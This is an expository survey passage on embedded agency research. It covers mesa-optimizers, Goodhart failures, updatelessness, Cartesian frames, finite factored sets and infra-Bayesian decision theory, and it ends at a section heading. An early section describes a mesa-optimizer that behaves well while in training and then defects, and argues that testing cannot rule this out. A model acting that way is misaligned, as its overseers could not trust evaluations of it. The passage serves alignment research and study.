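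An agent may give its parts their own goals in order to divide a large task. For example, an agent that builds houses might set up a subsystem to design the stairs. If the subsystem cares only about stairs, it may spoil the house to improve them. But if it cares about the whole house, it is a second house-builder, and the agent has not divided the task. The subsystem therefore needs a goal that is smaller than the agent's but still depends on it in the right way. Delegating to a successor is different because the successor can be big enough to learn everything its predecessor wants.

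Search is the more troublesome reason. Machine learning engineers find it easier to write a program that searches for a good translation system than to write one directly. If the search covers a rich enough space of programs, the program it finds may itself be searching for something. The outer search is called the base optimizer, and the program it found is called a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer must do well at the base optimizer's objective, or the search would have rejected it, but its own goal will probably be something easier to pursue. A search for a good pizza-maker might find a program whose goal is to knead dough. In a real example, evolution selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things.

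A capable mesa-optimizer might also realize that it is in training, behave well until training ends, and then stop. To show how hard it is to rule this out by testing, Demski and Garrabrant imagine a developer who wants a program that prints only 1s and who can watch the output but not read the code. For a program $p$ that eventually prints a 0, let $W_p$ be the time until it does, and let $BB(L)$ be the largest $W_p$ among programs of length $L$. To be sure of a program of that length, the developer has to watch it for longer than $BB(L)$. But $BB$ is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The average case is no better. There are about $2^L$ programs of length $L$, so even if only one of them is slow to fail, the average is at least about

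$$\frac{BB(L)}{2^L},$$

which also outgrows every computable function. Favouring programs that run quickly doesn't help much either, because a slightly longer program can delay its 0 enormously.

This argument applies to arbitrary programs and leaves open how often a real search would find a treacherous one. The later post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* questions the comparison with evolution. Evolved designs had to fit into a genome, which favours compact solutions, whereas today's neural networks have far more parameters than they need. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, replied that training would still favour search, partly because some heuristics are useful for almost any problem. At least some of this dispute is about how particular training methods behave, so a definition of embedded agency would not resolve it.

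### A common cause

Ontological crises and mesa-optimizers can both arise in an agent outside the world, which counts against the simplest argument for unity, that all four problems come from putting the agent inside it. Demski and Garrabrant rightly describe Alexei's advantages as only "partially made possible" by his separation from the game. He could still have an ontological crisis if he cared about a character in the game and then learned that the program contained only an array of pixels. An AIXI-like machine could produce a mesa-optimizer if it ran a search on its private work tapes and found a program with other goals. The problem arises there because the agent has parts and searches over programs. Being inside the world makes both problems more likely, because a small agent starts with crude models and has to break its tasks up.

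Even if the four subproblems have a common cause, they may not have a common solution. Demski and Garrabrant end their survey of the subproblems by listing what nobody knows how to do: think about an environment bigger than oneself, work out the consequences of actions in it, think about what one wants, and reliably produce actions that achieve it. They introduce each item after the first with a phrase such as "even when we can do that", which suggests that the tasks are separate and that finishing one would leave the next still to do.

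The common cause also gives no standard of success. Orseau and Ring's 2012 equation gave one for an agent fully inside its world, but Demski and Garrabrant find it unsatisfying because it defines intelligence through a designer who views reality from outside and selects which agent to put in. They want a theory of rational belief that an agent can use from inside the world, which narrows the search for a criterion but does not supply one.

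### How the parts depend on each other

A second argument is that the problems are entangled. Parts, self-improvement and copies are linked, as described earlier, and so are world-models and delegation. According to a classic argument for Bayesian updating, anyone who changes their beliefs in another way can end up acting against their own earlier plans. An agent too small for Bayesian updating therefore risks conflict with its future self.

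Goodhart's law provides more links. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes for the measure. It matters for delegation because an agent that can't state its goal exactly has to give its successor a substitute. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four ways for this to go wrong, and each leads into another part of the subject:

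- *Regressional.* A coach who picks basketball players by height will be disappointed on average, because the tallest players are not the best by the same margin. A Bayesian estimate corrects for this, but only if the prior is realistic, which is a question about world-models.
- *Extremal.* A measure may track the goal in ordinary cases and fail in the extreme cases that a strong optimizer seeks out. Again, a Bayesian correction needs a prior that anticipates such cases.
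- *Causal.* Umbrellas go with rain, but carrying one won't make it rain. To avoid this mistake, an agent has to know what would happen if it acted differently, which is the central question of decision theory.
- *Adversarial.* Something intelligent may manipulate the measure. If a search can produce mesa-optimizers, the manipulator may come from inside the agent.

Demski spelled out several of these links only in August 2020, in a long revision of the text. *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* lists the changes. He connected causal failures to decision theory and adversarial ones to mesa-optimizers, and withdrew an earlier statement that Bayesian estimates were "the end of the story" for regressional ones. He also added the argument about programs that print 1s and explained more fully why logic and probability are hard to combine. The revision made a much stronger case that the subproblems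 are entangled, but it didn't add a class of environments or a score.

Entangled problems can still need separate solutions. An aircraft designer can't choose the engines without considering the wings, but combustion and lift have separate theories. The revised text contains a similar case, the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 as a way to optimize without going to extremes. Suppose an agent has a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as one over what a careful person might do, and knows that its estimates of their value are too high by at most $c$ on average. A quantilizer picks at random from the fraction $f$ of actions with the highest estimates. In the worst case, all the error is in that fraction, so the expected overestimate is at most $c/f$. If $c$ is one dollar and the agent picks from the top 1%, the bound is 100 dollars.

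That is an exact guarantee against one kind of Goodhart failure, given the trusted distribution. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are also quantilizers. Goodhart's law and trust in a successor both come under robust delegation, so even one of their four subproblems contains problems that don't share a solution.

### Updatelessness as delegation

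The claim that the four subproblems are one problem would have better support if someone could turn one subproblem into another. Garrabrant attempted this for an open problem in decision theory a year before the survey, in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017).

A card game from the survey shows what updatelessness is for. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability $p$ that the card is High, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If she draws a Low card, showing it looks like the best move, because $p$ falls to 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob understands how Alice thinks. If she always shows Low cards, he will conclude that a hidden card is High, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws one. Her two policies compare as follows:

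$$\text{show Low cards: } \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 0.50, \qquad \text{never show: } \left(\tfrac12\right)^2 = 0.25.$$

Before the draw, Alice would want to commit to never showing her card. An updateless agent acts on that commitment even after seeing a Low card.

In this game Alice can work out the whole policy in advance. Garrabrant observes that in models where updatelessness is well defined, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only empirical facts, so it is never smarter than on its first day. It chooses a table of responses, and its later selves just look up what to do. But now suppose that the card depends on a digit of π that Alice has not yet calculated. By the time she plays, she may have calculated it and know that the other card was logically impossible. An updateless Alice should still respond as her earlier, ignorant self would have wanted. Garrabrant's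 argument is that this requires delegation:

1. For an agent never to be in conflict with its past or future selves, a single centre of control must govern it at all times.
2. That centre must be simple enough for the early agent to follow.
3. The later agent has learned more logic and can do things that the early agent can't understand, but the same centre must still govern it.
4. The later agent is therefore a powerful agent that works on behalf of a weaker one, as in robust delegation.

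The size of the task supports this view. With two actions and ten possible observations, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible tables of responses, and an updateless agent has to choose among them at the start, when it is least capable. When the observations include every theorem the agent might ever prove, it can't write down even one table, so it has to choose a program and trust its responses.

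Of the three arguments, this one best supports unity, because it explains why updatelessness is easy for empirical facts and hard for logical ones. It isn't a mathematical reduction, which would need exact statements of both problems and a way to turn any solution of one into a solution of the other. Even if someone discovered how a weak agent can make a strong one serve its wishes, Alice's early self would still need wishes about the case in which π has a different digit, so the question of impossible situations would remain. The argument also doesn't cover the five-and-ten problem or world-models.

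It does suggest a possible criterion, that an agent's earlier and later selves should not conflict. Subsystem alignment requires much the same of the agent's parts at a single moment, so one standard might cover two of the four parts of the problem and some of decision theory. But the standard has the same gap as tiling, since an agent whose beliefs are false and never change could meet it. Accuracy and success in the world would each need a separate standard.

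Some researchers have also come to doubt that full updatelessness is achievable. *Doubts about Updatelessness* traces part of this doubt to problems that depend on the digits of a mathematical constant. Soto (2024), who had worked on the subject with Demski, concluded in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that a fully satisfactory version looked unlikely. Soto suspected that updateless agents would do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they could remain stuck with their initial beliefs.

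### The objection from smallness

While Demski and Garrabrant's posts were still appearing, the pseudonymous reader nostalgebraist questioned, in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* (2018), whether the theory they wanted was possible. Theories of ideal reasoning, nostalgebraist argues, mostly share one construction. They begin with a set $S$ of practical strategies and define the ideal as a rule $R$ that finds the strategies in $S$ that are doing best and follows them. In general, $R$ is not in $S$. For Solomonoff induction, $S$ contains computable predictors and $R$ is uncomputable. For logical induction, $S$ contains efficient traders and $R$ is slower than any of them.

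Any agent that someone can build is a single member of $S$. If averaging over several models helps, a practical agent does it inside its own program, and $R$ describes only the extra benefit of averaging over all programs at once. A strong chess player makes nearly the same moves that the rule "consult every possible player and weight their advice by past results" would produce, but doesn't follow that rule even approximately.

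One reader replied with a different rule from chess, minimax search, which looks ahead through every possible continuation. It is perfect in theory but far too slow to use. A program that searches only a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning still plays well. nostalgebraist answered that an ideal has many approximations and does not determine which of them work. Ten terms of one series for π give 3.04, while the first term of another is right to six decimal places. Both series approach π, so π alone does not explain why one gets close so much faster. This answer seems right, although a designer can still use the ideal to know what the approximations should approach.

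Another reader raised reflective AIXI, an agent that can belong to the class of environments it reasons about. The reader considered it fully embedded and different from a physical agent only in having unlimited resources. nostalgebraist agreed that reflective AIXI is embedded in one important sense but pointed out that Demski and Garrabrant's text seems to exclude it. They write that embedded agents need "resource-limited, logically uncertain updates" and are not Bayesian, whereas reflective AIXI has unlimited resources and is Bayesian. A theory built on reflective AIXI can explain why that agent is well designed, but not whether a given robot is well designed.

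Demski and Garrabrant's position is not entirely clear. They call reflective oracles a very general solution to the grain of truth problem and don't object to a theory merely because nobody could run it, yet they count the need for unlimited processing power as a major limitation. The results on reflective AIXI are among the best in the field if each of the four features is a separate difficulty, but they are not about embedded agents if an agent must have all four to count as embedded. A formal statement would have to specify its class of agents, which would settle whether all four are required.

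### Abstraction as the common core

In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), Wentworth proposed that most of the problems reduce to one that isn't on the list, the problem of abstraction. He uses the term to mean discarding information about a system while keeping enough to answer some class of questions reliably. A street map of New York omits potholes and water mains but still gives the distance from Times Square to the Metropolitan Museum. Similarly, physicists can replace the positions of a gas's many particles with a few averages and still predict its pressure.

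Wentworth describes each subproblem in terms of maps and territory. World-models are maps smaller than their territory, so they must discard information, and an ontological crisis is a failure to translate between an old map and a new one. For decision theory, changing something on the map should have the same result as changing the corresponding thing in the territory, and the agent must be able to find its own computations on the map. Self-improvement means changing the process that makes the maps. Subsystem alignment also requires an agent to recognize other map-makers, including those inside itself, by a method a computer can carry out.

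The proposal comes close to a criterion for choosing the map that discards the most while still accurately answering a given class of questions about a given territory. But it doesn't determine which questions matter, and so far it barely covers maps that change what they describe. If enough drivers follow a traffic map to an empty road, the road fills up and the map becomes wrong because they believed it. Wentworth suggests that such a map should randomize its recommendations, as players do in a Nash equilibrium, but he admits that nobody has defined the rules of this game. He expects them to follow from a theory of ordinary maps. He also excludes some problems, such as how an agent should treat its copies or make its code run faster, and presents the argument as an intuition, not a proof. Another reader recalled results from game theory in which finding the best abstraction is at least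 as hard as solving the whole game, which would be a problem for an agent that abstracts to save effort.

Demski replied that self-reference may change what beliefs are, so a theory of ordinary maps could start from the wrong kind of object. His larger disagreement was about time. An agent that hasn't worked out all the consequences of its beliefs can't be expected to get any particular decision right. A theory can require only that the agent's decisions improve as it learns, which is roughly what logical induction requires of beliefs. He therefore treated an agent's delegation to its future self as central, whereas Wentworth wanted to leave it for later.

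Wentworth largely accepted that delegation was important but thought a theory of single decisions had to come first. He noted that people knew that cats pursue goals, and knew many of those goals, long before they knew about evolution. Demski answered that cats don't get everything right on the first try either, and that researchers had already studied single decisions much more than learning. But he conceded that theories of long-run learning imply little about finite problems, and that he had sometimes considered the single decision the harder case. A cat lives for perhaps fifteen years, so a guarantee about the infinite long run implies nothing about how well it should hunt tomorrow. A standard for tomorrow's hunt would have to be one a cat's brain can meet, and neither Wentworth nor Demski had one.

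## 2020 to 2021: Cartesian frames and the boundary between agent and world

Garrabrant's next project moved from standards of good choice back to the missing boundary between agent and world. The dualistic model assumes one fixed boundary, but real situations seem to allow many. For example, a football team can count as one agent whose environment is the pitch and the other team, but each player can also count as an agent whose environment includes the teammates. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), the first of twelve posts, Garrabrant treats each such division as a "frame" that someone imposes on the world, and compares different frames over the same set of possible worlds.

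### A table of options

A Cartesian frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds has three parts:

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W.$$

- $A$ is the set of options open to the agent.
- $E$ is the set of options open to the environment.
- $a \cdot e$ is the world that results when the agent takes option $a$ and the environment takes option $e$.

Mathematicians already knew Cartesian frames as Chu spaces. Garrabrant renamed them because he interprets them as descriptions of agency, which raises different mathematical questions.

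A small frame can be written as a table. Suppose a woman decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing whether it will rain. Each of the four possible worlds can be labeled with two letters, U (umbrella) or N (no umbrella) and R (rain) or S (sun).

| | rain | sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| take umbrella | UR | US |
| leave it | NR | NS |

This looks like the table for a game, except that the cells contain worlds instead of payoffs. Swapping the rows and columns gives an equally valid frame in which the weather is the agent and the woman is its environment.

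### Control and observation

A frame has no channels for actions and percepts, so Garrabrant derives substitutes for them from the table. A property of the world, such as "she has an umbrella", is a set $S$ of possible worlds. The agent can

- *ensure* $S$ if some row lies entirely inside $S$;
- *prevent* $S$ if some row lies entirely outside $S$;
- *control* $S$ if it can do both.

The woman can ensure that she stays dry by taking the umbrella, but she can't prevent it, because the sun may shine. She therefore does not control whether she stays dry. In this table she controls only whether she has an umbrella. The definition counts everything she can make true or false, so it doesn't need to specify whether her "output" is a nerve signal, a movement of her arm or the position of the umbrella.

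The substitute for input is less obvious. An agent observes $S$ if it can make its choices depend on $S$ in every possible way. Formally, for any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$ there must be an option $a$ such that, for every $e$,

$$a \cdot e = \begin{cases} a_0 \cdot e & \text{if } a \cdot e \in S,\\ a_1 \cdot e & \text{if } a \cdot e \notin S. \end{cases}$$

In the table above, the woman does not observe whether it is raining, because no row corresponds to "take the umbrella if it rains and otherwise leave it". If she looks out of the window first, she has four options:

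| | rain | sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| take umbrella | UR | US |
| leave it | NR | NS |
| take it only if it rains | UR | NS |
| take it only if it is sunny | NR | US |

The table now has a row for every rule that depends on the weather. Rain is observable to her because she has these four options, although the table does not represent any way of seeing it. She has also gained control over whether the umbrella matches the weather.

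An agent can't both control and observe the same property if the environment has at least one option. Suppose she controls $S$, and let $e$ be any environment option. Given $e$, she has an option $a_1$ that leads to a world in $S$ and another option $a_0$ that leads to a world outside it. If she also observed $S$, she would have an option $a$ that gives the same result as $a_0$ when that result is in $S$ and the same result as $a_1$ when it is not. This is a contradiction, because if $a \cdot e$ is in $S$, it equals $a_0 \cdot e$, which is outside $S$, and if $a \cdot e$ is outside $S$, it equals $a_1 \cdot e$, which is in $S$.

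The liar machine caused the same trouble for oracles, and randomizing solved it there. Garrabrant suggested a similar fix for frames, a weaker kind of observation in which choices can depend on a property only continuously. This might let players in a game know each other's probabilities while choosing their own, but he left it for future work.

"Observe" here means only "be able to condition one's choices on", which has little to do with knowing, so the definitions have some odd consequences. A bystander with a single option observes everything, because every rule about what to do selects that option. An agent that chose both the weather and whether to carry an umbrella would control everything and observe nothing.

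A third column can represent the possibility that a meteor destroyed the Earth before the woman was born. Every row has the same world, M, in that column. She can ensure only properties that include M and prevent only properties that exclude it, so she controls nothing. She can still ensure that *if* there is no meteor she has an umbrella, and deleting the meteor column restores her control. Unlike AIXI's hypotheses, a frame can therefore represent a world without its agent. This does not answer Bensinger's objection about the anvil, though, because the modeller writes the agent's destruction into the table.

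### Changing the level of description

Suppose the woman can carry the umbrella in her left hand or her right, and the worlds in $W$ do not record which. The table then has two identical rows. As Garrabrant describes in *Biextensional Equivalence*, two frames are biextensionally equivalent if deleting all duplicate rows and columns makes them the same apart from labels. Most of the theory treats equivalent frames as interchangeable.

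A Cartesian frame treats two possible versions of an embedded agent as the same option exactly when they make no difference to the world as the frame describes it. The two programs in Soares's game Heating Up differ only in how hot they run, so they are separate rows of the frame whenever its description of the world includes heat. A frame can therefore represent a side effect of thinking that Hutter's model leaves out.

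The frame depends on what the worlds record, and Garrabrant has a simple operation for changing this. Given a function $p$ from detailed worlds to coarser ones, it replaces every entry $w$ in the table with $p(w)$. For example, let $p$ keep only whether the woman is dry or wet. Her four options become

| | rain | sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| take umbrella | dry | dry |
| leave it | wet | dry |
| take it only if it rains | dry | dry |
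| take it only if it is sunny | wet | dry |

Two of the rows are duplicates. Deleting them leaves her with the same two options as someone who never looked out of the window, so looking gains her nothing if staying dry is all that matters.

Coarser descriptions can also add observations. Suppose the description of each world includes whether she looked out of the window. When it rains, "take it only if it rains" then no longer leads to the same world as "take umbrella", because she looked in one case and not in the other. Rain is therefore no longer observable, even though she looks at it. It becomes observable again if the description omits whether she looked. In Garrabrant's example, an AI must say whether a number is prime, and it can observe primality only if the description omits whether the AI is hot.

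If a description is so detailed that any two options always lead to different worlds, an agent with more than one option observes nothing except what is settled in advance. To observe anything else, it would need an option that matches $a_0$ in some columns and a different option $a_1$ in others, but an option that matches $a_0$ in even one column must be $a_0$. One reader of the introduction pointed out that the microscopic laws of physics behave like this, because they never turn two different states into the same one. An agent therefore has inputs in Garrabrant's sense only under a description that leaves something out. This supports the view that the boundary belongs to the description and not to the physics, but it also means that someone has to choose the description.

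*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), which presents the theory for philosophers, connects this choice with a problem that the statistician Leonard Savage raised. People make decisions using small models of a situation, and Savage asked what guarantees that the best act in a small model is also the best in a bigger one. Frames make it easy to write down both models and the function between them. A guarantee would also need an account of which act is best, and frames don't include one.

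### Agents inside agents

A dualistic model can contain several agents side by side, but it has trouble with agents that overlap, such as a company, its sales department and an assistant who works there. Cartesian frames represent such overlap with a single relation, that of subagent. Agent $C$ is a subagent of agent $D$ if $C$ is in effect playing a game whose outcome is $D$'s choice.

There are two basic ways for this to happen. One is commitment, which removes rows from the table. If the woman at the window resolves to ignore the weather, she gives up two of her four options and becomes the woman in the first table. The other is teamwork, in which the team's options are pairs of choices made by its members. If $X$ and $Y$ are the members' options, $Z$ is the team's environment and $f(x,y,z)$ is the resulting world, then

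$$\text{team} = (X \times Y,\; Z), \qquad \text{one member} = (X,\; Y \times Z).$$

The only difference is which side of the boundary $Y$ is on. The same woman can be a team in this sense. Let one member decide what to do if it rains and another decide what to do if it is sunny. From the first member's side, the table is

| | rain | sun, other member takes umbrella | sun, other member leaves it |
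| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| take umbrella | UR | US | NS |
| leave it | NR | US | NS |

Without the window, she could not be divided this way. One of Garrabrant's equivalent definitions of observing $S$ is that the agent can be split into one part for when $S$ is true and another for when it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that every case of subagency is a combination of the two basic kinds, in which the larger agent first commits to some of its options and the subagent is then a member of the resulting team.

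A larger agent can be a subagent of a smaller one. Suppose Alice can choose cake, choose pie, or let Bob choose. She is a member of the team "Alice and Bob", which chooses cake or pie. If Alice commits to not letting Bob choose, her table has the same two options as the team's. The team is therefore also a subagent of Alice, even though their tables are not equivalent.

Frames also represent time by moving choices across the boundary, from the agent to the environment. Suppose the woman packs an umbrella in the evening and decides whether to wear boots in the morning, after seeing the weather. In a frame that covers both decisions, she doesn't observe the weather, because her packing can't depend on it. If the frame treats the packing as part of the environment, only the boots are left to choose, and the weather becomes observable. Garrabrant proves that, in general, an agent that passes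 through time in this way never gains control over anything and never loses an observation.

This part of the theory bears most directly on whether embedded agency is one problem. In early drafts of the 2018 posts, Garrabrant used the word "subagent" in the titles of the parts on both robust delegation and subsystem alignment. He later argued that a component of an agent and the same agent after a commitment are best seen as a single concept, citing the simplicity of their shared definition as partial support. His work started from the boundary between agent and world but also produced tools for describing an agent's parts and its later selves, which is the kind of evidence that would favour a common cause.

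The definition's support for a common cause is doubtful, because it describes what a subagent *can* do, not what it wants. A loyal sales department and a treacherous one can have the same table, so the definition doesn't address the question that makes subsystem alignment hard. The support is even weaker for successors, because a later self in this theory is the earlier self with some choices removed. It can never be the more capable successor that makes robust delegation hard. Garrabrant acknowledged a related weakness. He considered frames "very updateless" and called connecting them with logical uncertainty a major open problem.

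### A language without a task

The definition of a frame is exact, so Cartesian frames pass the first of the four tests, provided that someone supplies the worlds and the table. They don't pass the second, because a frame has no probabilities, no goals and no rule for choosing a row. Success for an agent is therefore undefined, and there is no way to ask whether a solution exists.

Cartesian frames address the four features of embeddedness unevenly. They help most with the missing boundary between agent and world and with the agent's parts. They represent self-modification only as giving up options. They only partly represent the agent's smallness, because a coarse set of worlds can stand for a simplified model, but the frames ignore the computation that thinking requires. For example, "Take the umbrella only if the millionth digit of π is even" is a row in the frame, and so an available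 option, whether or not the agent could work out the digit.

Garrabrant left the task out deliberately. He wrote that he was building "a calculus of what the agent could do", and that utility functions and facts about behaviour might come later. He said he wanted to share a new perspective, which mattered more to him than the mathematics expressing it, and to find collaborators who would work within it. He hoped that frames would replace the dualistic model as the standard way to talk about agents. The 2021 paper lists adding probabilities over environments as future work, because without them one can't state in the theory that an agent maximizes expected utility.

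Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarized the posts in his Alignment Newsletter, understood them the same way. He called the theory a paradigm that helps people think about agency, and warned against expecting it to reveal, for example, where the agents are inside a neural network. He illustrated the definitions with the atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight while the ice sheets "choose" whether to melt. The atmosphere isn't an agent, but it has a valid frame, and nothing in the theory distinguishes the frames of real agents from the rest.

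Shah also noted that the theory takes choice as basic, so it does not apply directly to deterministic physical laws. If the woman and the weather both follow such laws from a fixed starting point, only one of the four worlds happens. A modeller who fills in the other three cells has already decided what would have happened if the woman had chosen differently. In the five-and-ten problem, the table would list the right payoff for each bill, but the difficulty was finding those payoffs from inside the world.

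Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that properties philosophers have proposed as essential to agency are relative to a frame of reference, and conclude that any basic science of agency has to allow for this. If they are right, Cartesian frames are not defective for failing to pick out one true boundary between agent and world. But a theory would still need a standard for which frames are useful for which purposes, and Garrabrant's has none.

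### Proofs that a computer can check

The theory of Cartesian frames is precise enough for a computer to check. Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist, formalized it in HOL, a theorem prover that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. To do this, he had to make decisions that the posts had left open. For instance, the theory uses frames whose agents are sets of relations between frames, and it also requires a collection of all frames over $W$. If agents can be any size, that collection is too big to be a set. Every set of frames could be the agent of some frame, so there would be at least as many frames as sets of frames, which contradicts Cantor's theorem. One solution is to allow only finite frames, and Garrabrant thought that little would be lost.

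Kumar also found a mistake in Garrabrant's *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020). The post claimed that an agent free to act as either of two others controls exactly what at least one of those two controls. As a counterexample, suppose one agent can guarantee cake but not pie, and another pie but not cake. Neither controls which dessert arrives, but an agent that could act as either would. Garrabrant, who had called the proof trivial, withdrew the claim.

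Checking of this kind shows that the theorems follow from the definitions, but it can't show that the definitions are the right ones for embedded agents. Even a complete formalization of Cartesian frames would contain no standard of success like the score in Solomonoff's problem.

### Finite factored sets

In May 2021 Garrabrant presented a successor theory, finite factored sets. It starts from the same kind of set of worlds but divides the set into factors instead of assuming an agent with options. Each factor is a question about the world with at least two possible answers, and every choice of one answer per factor must pick out exactly one world.

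The set of four umbrella worlds can be factored into two questions in three ways. Three yes-or-no questions split the worlds evenly: whether the woman has the umbrella, whether it is raining, and whether the umbrella matches the weather. The answers to any two of these identify the world. (There is also a trivial factorization, with the single question "which of the four?") The woman's first table corresponds to the factors "umbrella" and "rain". Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which Garrabrant took as a model, begins with variables that someone has already chosen, whereas Garrabrant's theory also studies the choice of variables.

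Time then comes from the factors. The history of a question is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle it, and one question comes no later than another if its history is contained in the other's. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the umbrella matches the weather on 90% of rainy days and 90% of sunny ones. Matching is then independent of the weather. The umbrella is not independent of the weather, since she carries it on 90% of rainy days and only 10% of sunny ones. Let $h$ stand for history. Then:

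1. If the independence is no coincidence, the weather and the matching have no factors in common: $h(\text{weather}) \cap h(\text{match}) = \varnothing$.
2. The umbrella and the matching together determine the weather, so $h(\text{weather}) \subseteq h(\text{umbrella}) \cup h(\text{match})$.
3. It follows that $h(\text{weather}) \subseteq h(\text{umbrella})$, so the weather comes first.

Someone who knew only that umbrellas and rain occur together could not tell which came first. Pearl's methods have difficulty with a question like "does it match?" because other variables completely determine the answer.

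The new theory repaired two weaknesses of Cartesian frames. The modeller has to supply the order of events in a frame, but in the new theory the order can follow from the factors. Probability also fits naturally into the new theory. Garrabrant proved that two questions have no factors in common exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. With a suitable definition, the same holds when some further fact is already known.

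The theory leaves a great deal open. The inference about the weather needs exact independence, and would fail if the umbrella matched on 90% of rainy days and 91% of sunny ones. The main theorem covers only finite sets. Someone must supply the set of worlds and either the factors or the probabilities from which to infer them, then decide which factors belong to the agent. An agent in this theory has no goals and no limits on its computation. A world in which a digit of π is different must either be in the set from the start or be left out.

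## 2021 to 2025: infra-Bayesian physicalism

A Cartesian frame shows what an agent could do but contains no beliefs to guide its choice. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel started from beliefs, and in August 2020 they began publishing a theory of agents too small to describe their world fully, with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In November 2021 they extended the theory to agents inside the world and called the result infra-Bayesian physicalism. Of all the candidates, it comes closest to a single statement of how an agent locates itself in the world, what would happen if the agent acted differently, and what its goals refer to.

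### Hypotheses that leave things open

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives every event one probability. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, for example all those in which the chance of rain is between 30% and 45%. The agent has no view about which member of the set is right. This is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight. The agent rates each action by its worst expected utility over the set $K$ and takes the action that comes out best:

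$$\arg\max_a \min_{\mu \in K} \mathbb{E}_\mu[u(a)].$$

Suppose a street vendor has to choose between selling ice cream, which brings in $100 on a dry day and nothing in the rain, and soup, which brings in $60 in any weather. Expected takings change in a straight line with the chance of rain, so only the two extreme distributions matter:

| | 30% rain | 45% rain | worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
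| ice cream | $70 | $55 | $55 |
| soup | $60 | $60 | $60 |

The vendor sells soup. A Bayesian who gave the two distributions equal weight would expect $62.50 from ice cream and sell that instead.

The advantage of this rule is that a hypothesis can be true without being complete. If the real distribution is anywhere in the set, the vendor's expected takings are at least the worst case. In the earlier coin example, the hypothesis "somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4" would have included the fair coin.

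Kosoy gave a more general example in an interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research (Filan 2021). An agent watching a sequence of bits can consider the hypothesis that every second bit is 0 and leave the other bits open, even if no computer could predict them. If it earns a dollar for each correct prediction, the hypothesis guarantees it at least half the possible money. Averaging over all the distributions in the set would lose this advantage, because the average is a single distribution that makes definite predictions about the other bits. In a second interview, Kosoy explained that a Bayesian agent can fail to learn even the regular bits if those predictions are wrong (Filan 2022). Reflective AIXI's predictor can also learn such partial patterns, but it needs an oracle.

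The agent still has to find out which hypotheses hold. It gives each set $K_i$ an ordinary prior weight $\zeta_i$ and values a policy at

$$\sum_i \zeta_i \min_{\mu \in K_i} \mathbb{E}_\mu[u].$$

Infra-Bayesian agents therefore average over hypotheses, as Bayesians do, and are pessimistic only within each one.

This also suggests a way for agents to deal with their equals. Kosoy considers reflective oracles fragile because all the agents have to use the same one. Infra-Bayesian agents don't need a shared oracle, since each can leave the others' behaviour partly unspecified. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, planning for the worst case is optimal. In 2021, Kosoy expected that guarantees could be proved for other games, but had not yet proved them.

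### Keeping to a plan

Worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins $90 if it is yellow. Otherwise, the agent has to guess whether the ball is red or black, and wins $90 for guessing right. With 90 balls and a $90 prize, each winning ball adds a dollar to the expected prize.

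Before the draw, the best plan is to guess black. The black and yellow balls then all win, which makes exactly $60 on average. Guessing red might bring only $30, because there might be no yellow balls. The agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it simply updates every distribution in its set by Bayes's rule, it switches to red, against its own plan, because there might be no black balls, while red still has at least a one-in-three chance.

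Kosoy and Appel avoid this by having the agent record the value each distribution gave to the branches that did not happen. Suppose there are $n$ black balls and $60-n$ yellow ones. After the announcement, guessing black is worth $n$ for the black balls plus a recorded $60-n$ for the yellow ones, which is always 60. Guessing red is worth $30 + (60-n)$, which can be as little as 30, so the agent sticks to black. Kosoy acknowledged that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule in other terms.

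### Predictors

In Newcomb's problem, an infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about the prediction, meaning it considers either prediction possible without assigning probabilities to them. It also makes the strange assumption that its utility becomes infinite if it ever proves the predictor wrong. Nothing it observes will contradict this assumption, because the predictor is never wrong.

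| | predicted: one box | predicted: both boxes | worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| take both | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. Kosoy and Appel found a more natural form of the infinite utility, which otherwise looks like a trick. They represent an impossible event by an empty set of distributions, and the minimum over an empty set is infinity.

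The method fails when nothing tests the prediction. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. A predictor that wrongly expects the agent to take both will leave the large box empty. The agent then never faces a full box, so it can't prove the predictor wrong, and the worst case is $1,000 whatever it would have done. Kosoy's condition for the method to work, pseudocausality, rules out problems in which the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. She suggests viewing this as a condition for a decision problem to be fair. But with a perfect predictor, an agent committed to taking one box would get $1 million, so an agent using the method does lose something.

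### Which programs does the universe run?

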